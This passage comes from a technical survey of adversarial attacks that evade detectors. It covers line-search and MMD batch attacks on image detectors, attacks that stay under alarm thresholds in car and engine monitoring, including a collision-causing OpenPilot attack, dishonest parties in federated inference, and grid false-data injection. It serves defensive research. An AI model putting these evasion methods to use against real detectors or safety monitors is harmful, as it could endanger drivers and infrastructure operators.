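The adaptive attack in *USAD* subtracts the batch detector's statistic from the classifier's loss, with no adjustable weight between them. This fixed balance could waste part of the attack's budget, so a tuned weight or selective steps might evade the detector more often.

### Searching along a line

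Some detectors seem to impose two conflicting demands on an attacker. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes one based on two observations. Random noise hardly changes the network's output for a normal image, but a gradient-based attack can change the image's label in a few steps. The detector rejects an image if noise changes the output too much or if an attack takes too many steps to change the label.

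The two tests are meant to be hard to pass together. An adversarial image just across the decision boundary should fail the noise test. Pushing the image further across makes it more stable under noise, but changing its label again should then take too many steps, so it fails the second test.

Yu and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by adding four loss terms: one for the wrong label, one for stability under noise and two for being easy to attack. Only the first had an adjustable weight. They let the attack change each colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which often produced visible distortion, and accepted a false positive rate of 20%. In one version of the attack on ImageNet, the noise test caught 59% of attacks and the test for a chosen target class caught 21%. With larger steps, the noise test caught 7% and the target-class test caught 72%. The complete detector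 always caught at least 49%, which they attributed to a fundamental trade-off between the two tests.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the trade-off came from the attack. Minimising four terms together is difficult, and the defenders' version of PGD did not rescale the gradient, by taking its sign or in any other way. The gradient of the standard loss can be 100,000 times smaller when the network is confident than when it is uncertain, so the attack's steps could shrink to almost nothing.

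They replaced the four-term loss with a search along a straight line. First, 100 steps of ordinary PGD produce a high-confidence adversarial image x′. The attack then considers mixtures of this image and the original x:

x_α = α x′ + (1 − α) x

At α = 0 the image is the original, and at α = 1 it is the confident adversarial example. The line between them crosses the decision boundary. The attacker looks for a point far enough past the boundary to withstand noise but close enough that a few gradient steps can cross back.

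Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per image and sometimes missed a suitable point that a finer search would have found. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used a binary search. If the midpoint of the current range is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, the search continues in the half nearer the original. If it is too close, the search continues in the other half. Fourteen halvings locate α to within 0.0001. If an image fails both tests, the attack starts again with a new adversarial example.

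The search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. An image can pass both of the detector's tests because it can be stable under random noise and still be only a few gradient steps from another label. Random noise spreads its effect over thousands of directions, while gradient steps move directly toward the boundary. Normal images also have both properties, which is why they pass.

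### Making a whole batch look normal

To evade a batch detector, an attacker has to control how the altered images vary as a group. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (2022), Kaya, Zafar and colleagues first tried feature adversaries, giving each attacked image a different normal image to copy. At most layers, a batch detector still flagged more than 60% of batches of 100 images.

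Copying a guide image at several layers at once is difficult because a change that brings an image closer to the guide at one layer may move it further away at another. Kaya and colleagues ranked photographs of horses by their distance from photographs of ships at different layers. The correlation between the rankings was 0.77 for layers 2 and 5 but only 0.16 for layers 2 and 14.

Their statistical indistinguishability attack does not assign a guide to each image. It alters a whole batch together and tries to make the batch's distribution match that of normal images, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). At layer i, the similarity of images u and v is:

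kᵢ(u, v) = exp( −‖Fᵢ(u) − Fᵢ(v)‖² / (2σᵢ²) )

where Fᵢ gives the values at that layer and σᵢ is a bandwidth like the one in the density score. For an attacked batch A and a set of normal images N:

MMDᵢ² = average kᵢ within A + average kᵢ within N − 2 × average kᵢ between A and N

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.4 between the groups, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the average similarity between the groups rises to 0.6, the result is 0. An attacked image can therefore resemble different normal images at different layers, as long as the batch has the right distribution.

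The attack minimises:

γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(N, A) + Σⱼ L(x′ⱼ, tⱼ)

The first sum covers all the layers, and the second covers all the images in the batch, each with its own target label. Kaya and colleagues used 200 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03, about 8/255, and altered 250 images at a time. They chose normal images with the same mix of labels as the targets, and averaged over three such sets to avoid overfitting the attack to any one set.

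The attack had to target every layer. Attacking only the fifth layer reduced detection there to 3%, but a detector at the fourteenth layer still flagged every batch. Attacking only the last hidden layer left the batch easy to detect at most of the earlier layers.

This attack is still a weighted sum, and the weight γ matters. Kaya and colleagues tried different values on a CIFAR-10 network protected by SAMMD, a batch detector that uses features from the last hidden layer:

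| Weight γ | Attacks that produced the target label | Batches of 300 that SAMMD detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The researchers chose the weight that minimized detection while keeping the success rate above 95% where possible. Across three network designs and two datasets, 94% to 100% of the altered images got their target labels. Detectors at individual layers flagged at most 9% of batches of altered images, compared with up to 5% of normal batches. SAMMD flagged at most 6% of altered batches of 300, except on one CIFAR-10 network, where it flagged 28%. Ordinary attacks could be detected every time with fewer than 100 images.

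Larger batches gave the defender more evidence. SAMMD detected 78% of batches when it had 2,000 attacked images, half of them used for tuning, so the match to the normal distribution was close but not perfect. An attacker who sends fewer images could still avoid detection.

The attack also depended on access to the network. With full access, 97% of the images got their target labels, and the best single-layer detector flagged only 3% of batches of 100. When Kaya and colleagues computed the attack on one ResNet-50 network and tried it on another, those figures were 46% and 84%. Ordinary PGD transferred about as often but was detectable every time, so the attack was still somewhat harder to detect.

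Kaya and colleagues designed the attack for batches, but it also weakened detectors that inspect one image at a time. At a threshold that caught 95% of ordinary PGD attacks, the density score falsely flagged 40% of normal images. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new attacks, it flagged 95% of normal images, which is no better than guessing. For the log-odds test, the false-positive rate rose from 56% to 88%.

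The same method can disguise images that belong to none of the network's classes. Kaya and colleagues altered photographs of house numbers by at most 0.01 per colour value and gave them to a CIFAR-10 network with an outlier detector called ReAct. The detector had to flag 19% of normal images to catch 95% of the original photographs, and 95% of normal images to catch the same share of the altered ones.

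### How much extra distortion does evasion need?

Defenders sometimes accept that an attacker can evade their detector but argue that doing so makes the attack visible. *EagleEye* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2018) calls this the "adversary's dilemma". Many attacks make the smallest change that will work, which leaves the image very close to a decision boundary. The *EagleEye* detector tests for this by randomly changing influential parts of the image and measuring how much change is needed to alter the label. To evade it, an attacker has to move the image well beyond the boundary, with a larger change.

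Ji and colleagues reason that if the original image is a distance ρ from the boundary, the attacker must travel ρ to reach it and about another ρ to look equally safe on the other side. They suggest that 2ρ is roughly the distance between two genuine images, a difference a person would notice. But in their own measurements, adversarial examples were usually less than 1% as far from the original as the nearest real image of the target class, so doubling that distance would not make the change obvious.

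Their experiments provide better evidence. They continued four attacks past the point where the label changed, allowing up to four times the usual distortion. Depending on the attack and dataset, 27% to 95% of the images never got as far from the boundary as their originals. On photographs of house numbers, most of the images that did get that far needed more than 2.5 times the distortion of the ordinary attack. But these attacks did not include EagleEye's score in their objective. The dropout test also seemed difficult to evade until Carlini and Wagner found a better objective, so an attack designed for EagleEye might need less distortion.

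Carlini and Wagner measured the cost using attacks tailored to each detector. The table gives the average L2 distance between the original and the altered image:

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
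| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Inner-layer network (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

On MNIST, an attacker does face this dilemma with the density and dropout detectors. If the change were spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, increasing the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81 would change each pixel by about 14% of the full brightness scale instead of 7%. Carlini and Wagner found that people could begin to notice changes of this size.

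On CIFAR-10, evading the inner-layer detector required 34% more distortion, but the change was still invisible. The distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, that is a rise from about 0.8 of a step to about one step per value on the 0–255 scale. The dropout test required the most distortion to evade, increasing the distance about fivefold to 1.1, or about five steps per value. Carlini and Wagner still judged that change imperceptible.

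An attacker with a fixed budget for changing the image succeeds less often when it must fool the detector as well as the classifier. The selective attack on Dense Layer Analysis succeeded 83% of the time with a budget of 0.01 and every time with 8/255. A detector can therefore stop some attacks when the budget is very small, but none at a budget that researchers commonly allow.

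## Can an attack succeed while the output barely changes?

Some attacks can succeed while barely changing the output, whereas those described so far may change it a lot, as long as the result looks like an ordinary output. An attacker can flip the label of an image that is already close to a decision boundary, or change what an image means to people without changing the network's answer. If the network estimates a quantity, such as a distance, a small error may be enough to cause harm.

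### Flipping a label near a boundary

Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog" and assigns logits of (5.0, 4.9) to a photograph of a cat. An attack changes them to (4.95, 5.0), and the label becomes "dog". The logit vector moves only 0.11, compared with about 14 when the confident truck became a confident ship. The network's confidence in its answer falls only from 0.525 to 0.512. A detector that requires a confidence of at least 0.6 would reject both the original and the altered photograph.

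*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a common goal of robustness research as ensuring that if two images differ by at most ε, their logits differ by at most some δ. The lead of one class over another can then change by at most √2 · δ, which happens when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. A logit movement of about 0.07 is therefore enough to erase the cat's lead of 0.1.

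A defender with this guarantee could reject every image whose lead is √2 · δ or less. No attack within the budget could then turn a correctly labelled image into an accepted image with a wrong label. But this would also reject every normal image that is borderline, and ordinary training doesn't provide a useful limit δ. The attack needs an image that is already borderline, so it is easier for someone who can choose among many images than for someone who has to disguise a particular one.

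### Changing the meaning and keeping the output

A forger might want people to read a new digit on a cheque while the bank's network still reads the old one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance adversarial example. If f(x) is the network's label and O(x) is the label that people give, the altered image x′ meets three conditions:

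- The network's label stays the same: f(x′) = f(x).
- People's label changes to another class: O(x′) ≠ O(x).
- The change is within the budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In an ordinary adversarial example, people's label stays the same and the network's changes.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier for handwritten digits that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This makes it very resistant to small changes, since few of them push a pixel across 0.5. But an attacker can add grey strokes with a brightness of 0.45 to a "1" so that people see a "4". Because the classifier first turns these strokes black, every hidden layer and logit is the same as for the original image, and a detector that uses any of these values can't tell the two images apart.

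Ordinary networks discard information less obviously. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, exposed what a classifier ignores by building an invertible network for ImageNet. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The first 1,000 numbers, z_s, are the logits. The network does not use the remaining numbers, z_n, to choose a label. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network F backwards:

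x′ = F⁻¹(z_s of image 1, z_n of image 2)

The result looked like image 2 but had exactly the same probabilities as image 1 for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A gradient-based search produced the same kind of images for an ordinary ResNet-152, though the logits matched only approximately. The researchers blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network only for predicting the label. A network can do that from a few reliable cues, without using everything in the image that bears on the label.

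*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) later showed how to gradually change one image into another without changing the network's answer. To turn a photograph of a goose into one of a terrier, the method moves the image toward the terrier photograph in steps. At each step, it uses the projection from orthogonal projected gradient descent to keep the loss for "goose" almost unchanged, then makes a small correction to keep the network's confidence high.

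The experiment paired each of about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five target images. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the largest difference in pixel values between the final image and its target averaged 0.046, or about 12 steps on the 0–255 scale. The network's confidence in the original class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the original photograph to the final image.

These images are less of a new threat than they seem, because the final image is an ordinary adversarial example when compared with the terrier photograph. It is a terrier with a small change that makes the network classify it as a goose. The 2018 paper makes the general point that, without a limit on the change, the two definitions can describe the same image from different starting points. A detector that fails on such an image fails for the same reason it fails against logit matching.

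People may not recognise images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises 2023 experiments that generated images to match a photograph's values at a chosen layer. Images that matched deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them with close to chance accuracy. Adversarial training narrowed this gap between people and networks the most, but did not close it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed the result for single networks, but found that matching several networks at once could produce recognisable images. Much of what a network ignores may therefore be specific to that network, which would make several networks harder to fool in this way than one.

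### Asking people what the altered digits show

The limit ε makes the attack harder because the attacker must change the meaning of an image with a small alteration. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this was possible on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other classes, picked the one closest to the original, and altered the original to resemble it.

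When the limit was on the number of changed pixels (L0), the program grouped the differences into clusters and tried applying only some of them. For example, it turned an "8" into a "3" by erasing part of the outline. Successful L0 attacks changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. Other attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

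Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label:

| Budget | Automated attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels (L0) | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed label, and everyone agreed on 98 out of 100.

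The researchers then gave several networks the images that had changed people's answers, and counted how often each network agreed with the new label:

| Network | L0 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ with ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust classifier | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The samples were small because each automated attack started from 100 digits and only some of the results changed people's answers. Adversarial training with ε = 0.3 also does not guarantee robustness to the L0 attack or the larger L∞ budget. Even so, both robust networks did worse than the undefended one in every column.

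The clearest failure came from a network whose designers had proved that it would keep the original labels of at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automated attacks of that size, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when a change had turned the digit into a different one.

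These tests kept the network's label the same but may have changed its logits. A detector that uses logits might still detect some of the attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues did not test this. Their result is also compatible with the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarially trained networks have features that are harder to copy, because a network can represent two images differently and still give them the same label.

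### When the robustness budget is too large

Tramèr and colleagues explain these failures with a second distance, ε*(x), the smallest change to image x that makes people see another class. Suppose the smallest such change to a "3" alters 20 pixels and turns it into a "5". If a defender makes the network keep its label under any change of up to 25 pixels, the network will label that "5" as a "3". If the defender sets the limit at 15, the network can still change its label when 16 pixels are altered, even though people still see a "3".

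Choosing exactly 20 would not solve the problem, because some changes to more than 20 pixels leave the "3" readable, and the network may misclassify those images. Pixel distance does not match meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches it is as hard as classifying every image correctly, because anyone with such a distance could label an image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

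Even networks trained with L∞ budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than the undefended network, so an excessive budget is not the whole explanation. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that robust training favours cues that are hard to disturb but only happen to predict the label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts an "8" fairly well but has little to do with what makes a digit an "8". Training on rotated and shifted digits weakened such cues and brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

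It is less certain how far this applies to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could resist large changes. They cite work showing that an L∞ change of 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, but that is four times the usual budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept its answer over a wider range of mixed images than an ordinary ResNet-50. Across mixtures of one original and two altered images, its average confidence in the original class was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network. For a vision transformer, the average was lower with adversarial training (0.59) than without it (0.68).

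### Errors that stay below the alarm threshold

A network that estimates a steering angle or a distance can be wrong by any amount, whereas a classifier is wrong only when it picks the wrong class, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack. *UniAda* (2026), which attacks networks that output steering angles and acceleration, notes that an attack usually counts as successful when it changes the prediction by more than a set threshold. A detector has its own threshold, which may be higher than the smallest error that causes harm.

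Let H(x′) be the harm that an altered input causes, s(x′) the detector's score and τ its threshold. The worst undetected damage is:

D(τ) = max H(x′) subject to s(x′) ≤ τ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Raising τ reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more inputs to choose from, so D(τ) stays the same or grows. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues review this trade-off for systems such as power grids and water networks in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025). They call an attack stealthy if it keeps the detector's score at or below τ, and usually assume that the attacker knows the whole system, including τ.

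Suppose that a car estimates its heading from camera images, and a detector raises an alarm if an estimate is more than 1.5° from what the car's recent movement suggests. An attacker keeps the estimate wrong by exactly 1°. If nothing corrects the error, the car drifts sideways over the next 100 metres by:

100 m × tan 1° ≈ 1.75 m

In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the attack moves the centre of the car from the middle of the lane to the line without the detector raising an alarm. At 30 metres per second, this takes just over three seconds.

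A detector that remembers past errors can do better. One design in the review, the cumulative sum, adds each new error r to a running total S after subtracting an allowance b:

S ← max(0, S + r − b)

With an allowance of 0.5°, a constant error of 1° adds 0.5 to the total at every reading. The total reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after ten readings, or half a second at 20 readings a second. The attacker can avoid the alarm by reducing the error to 0.5°, which never increases the total. The car then drifts sideways by 0.87 metres for every 100 metres it travels, so it needs 200 metres to reach the line. The detector has halved the rate of drift, which helps only if something else corrects the car's course in time.

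The damage an attack can do while avoiding detection has a useful limit in some systems but not in others. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proves an upper limit for one class of control systems in which the attacker injects false data. The limit is higher for attacks that are allowed to be more detectable, and an attack that leaves no statistical trace cannot worsen performance at all. But *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) identifies conditions under which an attack on a camera-based controller can force the system into an unsafe state with little chance of detection. Systems that would quickly go out of control without a controller are more vulnerable.

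### Tests on cars and engines

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that uses a network to estimate the distance to the car in front. They altered the part of the camera image that showed that car to make it seem further away. To avoid a sudden jump, they optimised the trend of the estimated distance over time instead of the distance itself. They also kept the changes within the noise that the car's sensor filter expects. The attack started only when the car was already close to the one in front and approaching it.

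In driving tests on a real car, the attack increased the estimated distance by about 15 metres on average. In 1,000 simulated runs without safety systems or driver intervention, it always caused a collision. Random changes to the same part of the image caused one in 0.7% of runs. With a simulated driver and an emergency braking system that used the attacked camera, the attack succeeded in 82.6% of runs. Giving the braking system its own camera reduced this to 48.7%.

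The attack's success depended heavily on the simulated driver, which normally reacted to changes in the image only if they averaged more than 15%. With a threshold of 1%, the success rate fell to 20.4%, and with 0.5% it fell to zero. The experiments also did not include a detector trained to recognise unusual distance estimates, so they did not measure whether the attack would evade one, though the smooth errors are a reason to expect that it would.

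Newer attacks target networks that predict where other road users will go. *DTP-Attack* (2026) slightly alters the recorded path of a road user and multiplies the prediction error by 1.9 to 4.2. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) constrains both the past and future paths. Slight changes to a vehicle's path can then lead to a collision while the path looks harmless to the prediction network.

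An error in a driving network's output does not always change the car's steering. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Printed patterns changed the network's target direction, but rules based on GPS often kept the steering command unchanged. For one system, those rules alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in one simulated town. *GUARDIAN* (2026) deliberately adds a similar protection, a filter that keeps a controller within safety limits even if an attack has misled its network. Both protections reduce H, the harm from a given error, without having to detect the attack.

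The alternative is to narrow the set of outputs that the detector accepts. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for networks that estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left before it fails. A simple check that the estimate lies in a plausible range misses the most dangerous attack, which makes a failing engine look healthy. The paper's monitor instead uses the fact that remaining life never rises, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs.

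If recent estimates imply that an engine has 30 cycles left, and the monitor tolerates a deviation of 5, it accepts any estimate from 25 to 35. An attacker can therefore shift the estimate by at most 5 cycles without being detected. Raising the estimate to 35 is enough to postpone maintenance if the operator schedules it when the estimate falls to 32 cycles, but not if the threshold is 40.

On simulated engine data from NASA, the monitor reduced the reach of an undetected attacker from 0.529 to 0.046 for healthy engines, on a scale where 0 means no attack gets through. For attacks that hid a coming failure, it reduced the reach from 0.151 to 0. It flagged 2.7% of normal readings, against a target of 5%. An adaptive attacker defeated a Mahalanobis detector on 50.4% of readings from the same data.

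## What if the attacker can alter the outputs directly?

An attacker who can replace a model's output, unlike one who can only alter an image, can choose any output at all. If a detector sees just one output, this attacker can send an exact copy of a normal output for the wrong class, and no test of that output will find anything wrong. The defender needs something to compare it with, such as other outputs for the same input. (Defenders sometimes alter their own outputs too, which "What makes evasion harder, and by how much?" covers.)

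### Combining the answers of several parties

Federated inference provides such a comparison, because the server receives answers to the same query from several parties, such as hospitals, though it does not see their models or the data behind them. Dhasade and colleagues study a setting where up to f of the n parties are dishonest on any query, with f below n/2. The server does not know which parties are dishonest, and they may change from one query to the next.

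How much damage a dishonest party can do depends on the form of the answers. If the parties send logits, which can be any size, a single party can move the mean by any amount. If they send probabilities, each dishonest party can at most move a probability of 1 from the right class to a wrong one. Four dishonest parties out of 17 can therefore reduce the right class's lead in the mean by at most 8/17, or about 0.47. The mean still gives the right label if the lead would otherwise have been larger than that.

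To do better, the server can treat extreme answers as outliers. The median takes the middle value for each class. The trimmed mean sorts the n values for each class from v(1) to v(n), drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest:

TM = ( v(f+1) + … + v(n−f) ) / (n − 2f)

Suppose that five parties classify two photographs of trucks, and each divides its probability between "truck" and "automobile". Parties A to D are honest. They give "truck" probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35 for the first photograph, and 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 for the second. The table shows the combined probability of "truck" for different answers from party E, with f = 1:

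| Photograph | Party E's answer | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 (honest) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| First | 0 (false) | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.60 (honest) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.30 (false) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On the first photograph, the false answer pulls the mean below 0.5, but the median and the trimmed mean still give the label "truck". On the second photograph, party E sends the same answer as party D, and all three methods give the wrong label. The trimmed mean drops only one of the two answers of 0.30. A filter strict enough to reject both would also reject an honest party.

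These filters also need an honest majority. If three of the five parties send the same false answer, that answer is the median. Similarly, *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) reports that majority voting among language-model agents becomes considerably less effective once at least half of them are malicious.

### False answers within the range of honest disagreement

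A filter's output can be very close to the honest average and still give the wrong label. If the honest average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the filter returns (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the error is only 0.014, but the second class now has the highest probability instead of the first.

Dhasade and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that protects the label. They prove that the trimmed mean gives the same label as the honest average if:

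margin > 2 · ( √(κn / (n − f)) + √(f / (n − f)) ) · σ

where κ = ( 6f / (n − 2f) ) · ( 1 + f / (n − 2f) )

The margin is the gap between the top two classes in the honest average. The disagreement σ is the standard deviation of the parties' honest probabilities for the class they disagree about most.

With 17 parties, four of them dishonest, the trimmed mean's guarantee requires a margin of more than about 5.6σ. If σ is 0.05, a margin of 0.28 is enough. If σ is 0.18, the margin would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so the guarantee never applies. The plain mean is safe with any margin above 0.47, so the trimmed mean has the better guarantee only when the parties agree closely enough that σ is below about 0.08. The trimmed mean may do better in practice than its guarantee.

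Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, tested how well attackers can hide within the normal disagreement among honest parties. They studied training instead of inference. A server trained its own model on the combined predictions that 20 parties, nine of them dishonest, made for public images. Its defence, ExpGuard, reduces a party's weight whenever its predictions look unusual and carries the weights over from round to round.

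With only honest parties, the server's model reached 66.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100. In the first attack, the dishonest parties gave a probability of 1 to the class least similar to the one the honest parties predicted. ExpGuard kept the accuracy at 62.1%. Roux and colleagues then restricted the false predictions to mixtures of honest ones, and showed that the most damaging mixture is always an exact copy of a single honest party's prediction. Copying the most damaging prediction for each image reduced the accuracy to 46.4%.

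The disguise made the attacks weaker against the plain mean, which doesn't filter anything, because an attacker who has to look honest gives up some influence. Against a filter, a disguised attack can do more damage than an obvious one because it is less likely to be removed. *A Little Is Enough*, an earlier paper on distributed training, used the same idea on model parameters. Its attack shifted each parameter only slightly from the honest mean and got past both the trimmed mean and Krum, a defence that keeps only one participant's update.

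### Training the server against false answers

Dhasade and colleagues also replaced the fixed filter with a trained one, called DeepSet-TM. It passes each party's probabilities through a small network, takes the trimmed mean of the results, and uses a second small network to turn the mean into a combined answer.

The server prepares for attacks with adversarial training. It repeatedly picks a group of parties, searches for the false answers they could give that would cause the largest error, and adjusts the two networks to give the right label anyway. Because the order of the parties makes no difference to DeepSet-TM, there are 3,213 possible groups of up to four dishonest parties out of 17, compared with more than 61,000 if order mattered. Dhasade and colleagues sampled 300 groups at each training step. They added the trimmed mean only after training, to save computation.

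In the main experiments, each of the 17 parties trained a model on its own share of the data, with a different mix of classes. The server kept 10% of the training data for itself. Four parties then carried out one of six attacks:

- Each party reverses its own output.
- Each party gives a probability of 1 to the most likely wrong class in its own output.
- Each party gives a probability of 1 to the most likely wrong class in the server's combined output.
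- Each party gives a probability of 1 to the least likely class.
- Each party gives a probability of 1 to the class least similar to the predicted one.
- The parties use PGD to search for the most damaging answers.

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three of these attacks:

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 73.6% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
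| Least likely class | 66.6% | 66.1% | 74.9% | 76.0% |
| Most likely wrong class, from the combined output | 56.0% | 62.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |
| PGD | 39.2% | 41.7% | 44.9% | 49.6% |

The trimmed mean's accuracy fell by only three percentage points when attackers supported the least likely class, but by 17 when they supported the most likely wrong class. Some honest parties already lean towards that class, so a few false answers can be enough to put it ahead. Even without an attack, the median was more than six points less accurate than the mean.

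DeepSet-TM's advantage was larger on the other two datasets. Under the worst of the six attacks, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.2%, compared with 27.8% for the best fixed method. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the figures were 77.5% and 55.3%. Disagreement between the parties affected accuracy as the theorem predicts. When their CIFAR-10 data differed more, worst-case accuracy fell to 43.0% for DeepSet-TM and 16.4% for the trimmed mean. When their data were more alike, the figures were 51.2% and 36.2%.

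Trimming and adversarial training each provided most of the benefit of using both. In a test on CIFAR-100 that left out PGD, worst-case accuracy was 30.8% with neither, 55.0% with trimming, 54.1% with adversarial training and 56.7% with both. Adversarial training increased training time from at most a few minutes to about an hour and a half.

The true worst-case accuracy may be lower than these figures, because a better search than PGD might do more harm. DeepSet-TM had trained against a search much like the PGD attack, and on AG-News PGD only reduced its accuracy to 83.2%. Choosing the least similar class reduced it to 77.5%, although PGD could have produced the same answers. Tripling the number of PGD steps made no real difference, which suggests that the search had got stuck.

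### Repairing features from different sensors

Federated inference gives every party the same query, but the sensors in a phone and a watch record different things, so averaging their outputs makes no sense. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies devices that each send features to a central computer, which joins them into one vector and makes a prediction. The features from different devices are still related. When someone walks, for example, both the phone and the watch register movement. An autoencoder, a network that compresses normal data and reconstructs it, can learn which combinations of features are normal.

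An obvious repair is to project the received features onto the nearest normal combination. But a large enough error pulls the projection along with it. CoPur instead looks for a normal combination l that differs from what as few devices as possible sent. Counting the devices directly is too hard to optimise, so it adds up the distances:

minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖ subject to l being a normal combination

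where hᵢ is what device i sent.

Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity and read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9, and an attacker adds 2 to the first reading. A combination of readings is normal if all three are equal. The normal combination nearest to the altered readings in straight-line distance sets all three to the mean, 10.67, while the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences sets them to the median, 10.1. If the attacker had added 2,000, the mean would be about 677 and the median still 10.1. In this simple case, projection works like the mean and CoPur like the median.

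When the devices measure different things, recovery depends on how much their features overlap. Liu, Xie and colleagues show that CoPur recovers the original features exactly if the autoencoder reproduces normal features perfectly and any two normal combinations of features differ more, in total, across the honest devices than across the dishonest ones. If all the devices send identical features, CoPur can tolerate almost half of them being dishonest. But if two normal situations differ only in the features of one device, an attacker who controls that device can make either look like the other.

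One test of CoPur used ten groups of phone and watch data to predict whether the owner was sitting. When an attacker controlled one group, accuracy was 40.4% without a defence, 53.6% with projection and 79.0% with CoPur. Accuracy with CoPur also stayed high when the attacker reversed the signs of three groups' features and multiplied them by 10, but it fell noticeably with four groups.

The targeted attack in these tests was designed against the model without CoPur's repair step, so it was not adaptive. *RIP*, a later method for the same problem, criticises CoPur because false features close to the normal combinations may survive the repair. Dhasade and colleagues found a different weakness when they applied CoPur to logits. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of dishonest parties from one to four, or making their false logits 16 times as large, reduced its accuracy almost to chance. CoPur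 was more robust on CIFAR-100. Its guarantee covers errors of any size only if the features overlap enough, and these logits may not have met that condition.

### Errors that leave no trace

Electricity grids have a similar problem, for which there is an exact result. Operators estimate the state x of the grid, such as the voltage angles at different points, from many meter readings z:

z = Hx + e

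The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is the measurement error. The operator calculates the state x̂ that best fits the readings, usually by weighted least squares. The residuals z − Hx̂ are the differences between the actual readings and those expected from x̂. If their overall size ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the operator assumes that some readings are bad.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get past this test. The attacker picks any change c to the estimated state and adds Hc to the readings. The best estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residuals are:

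(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

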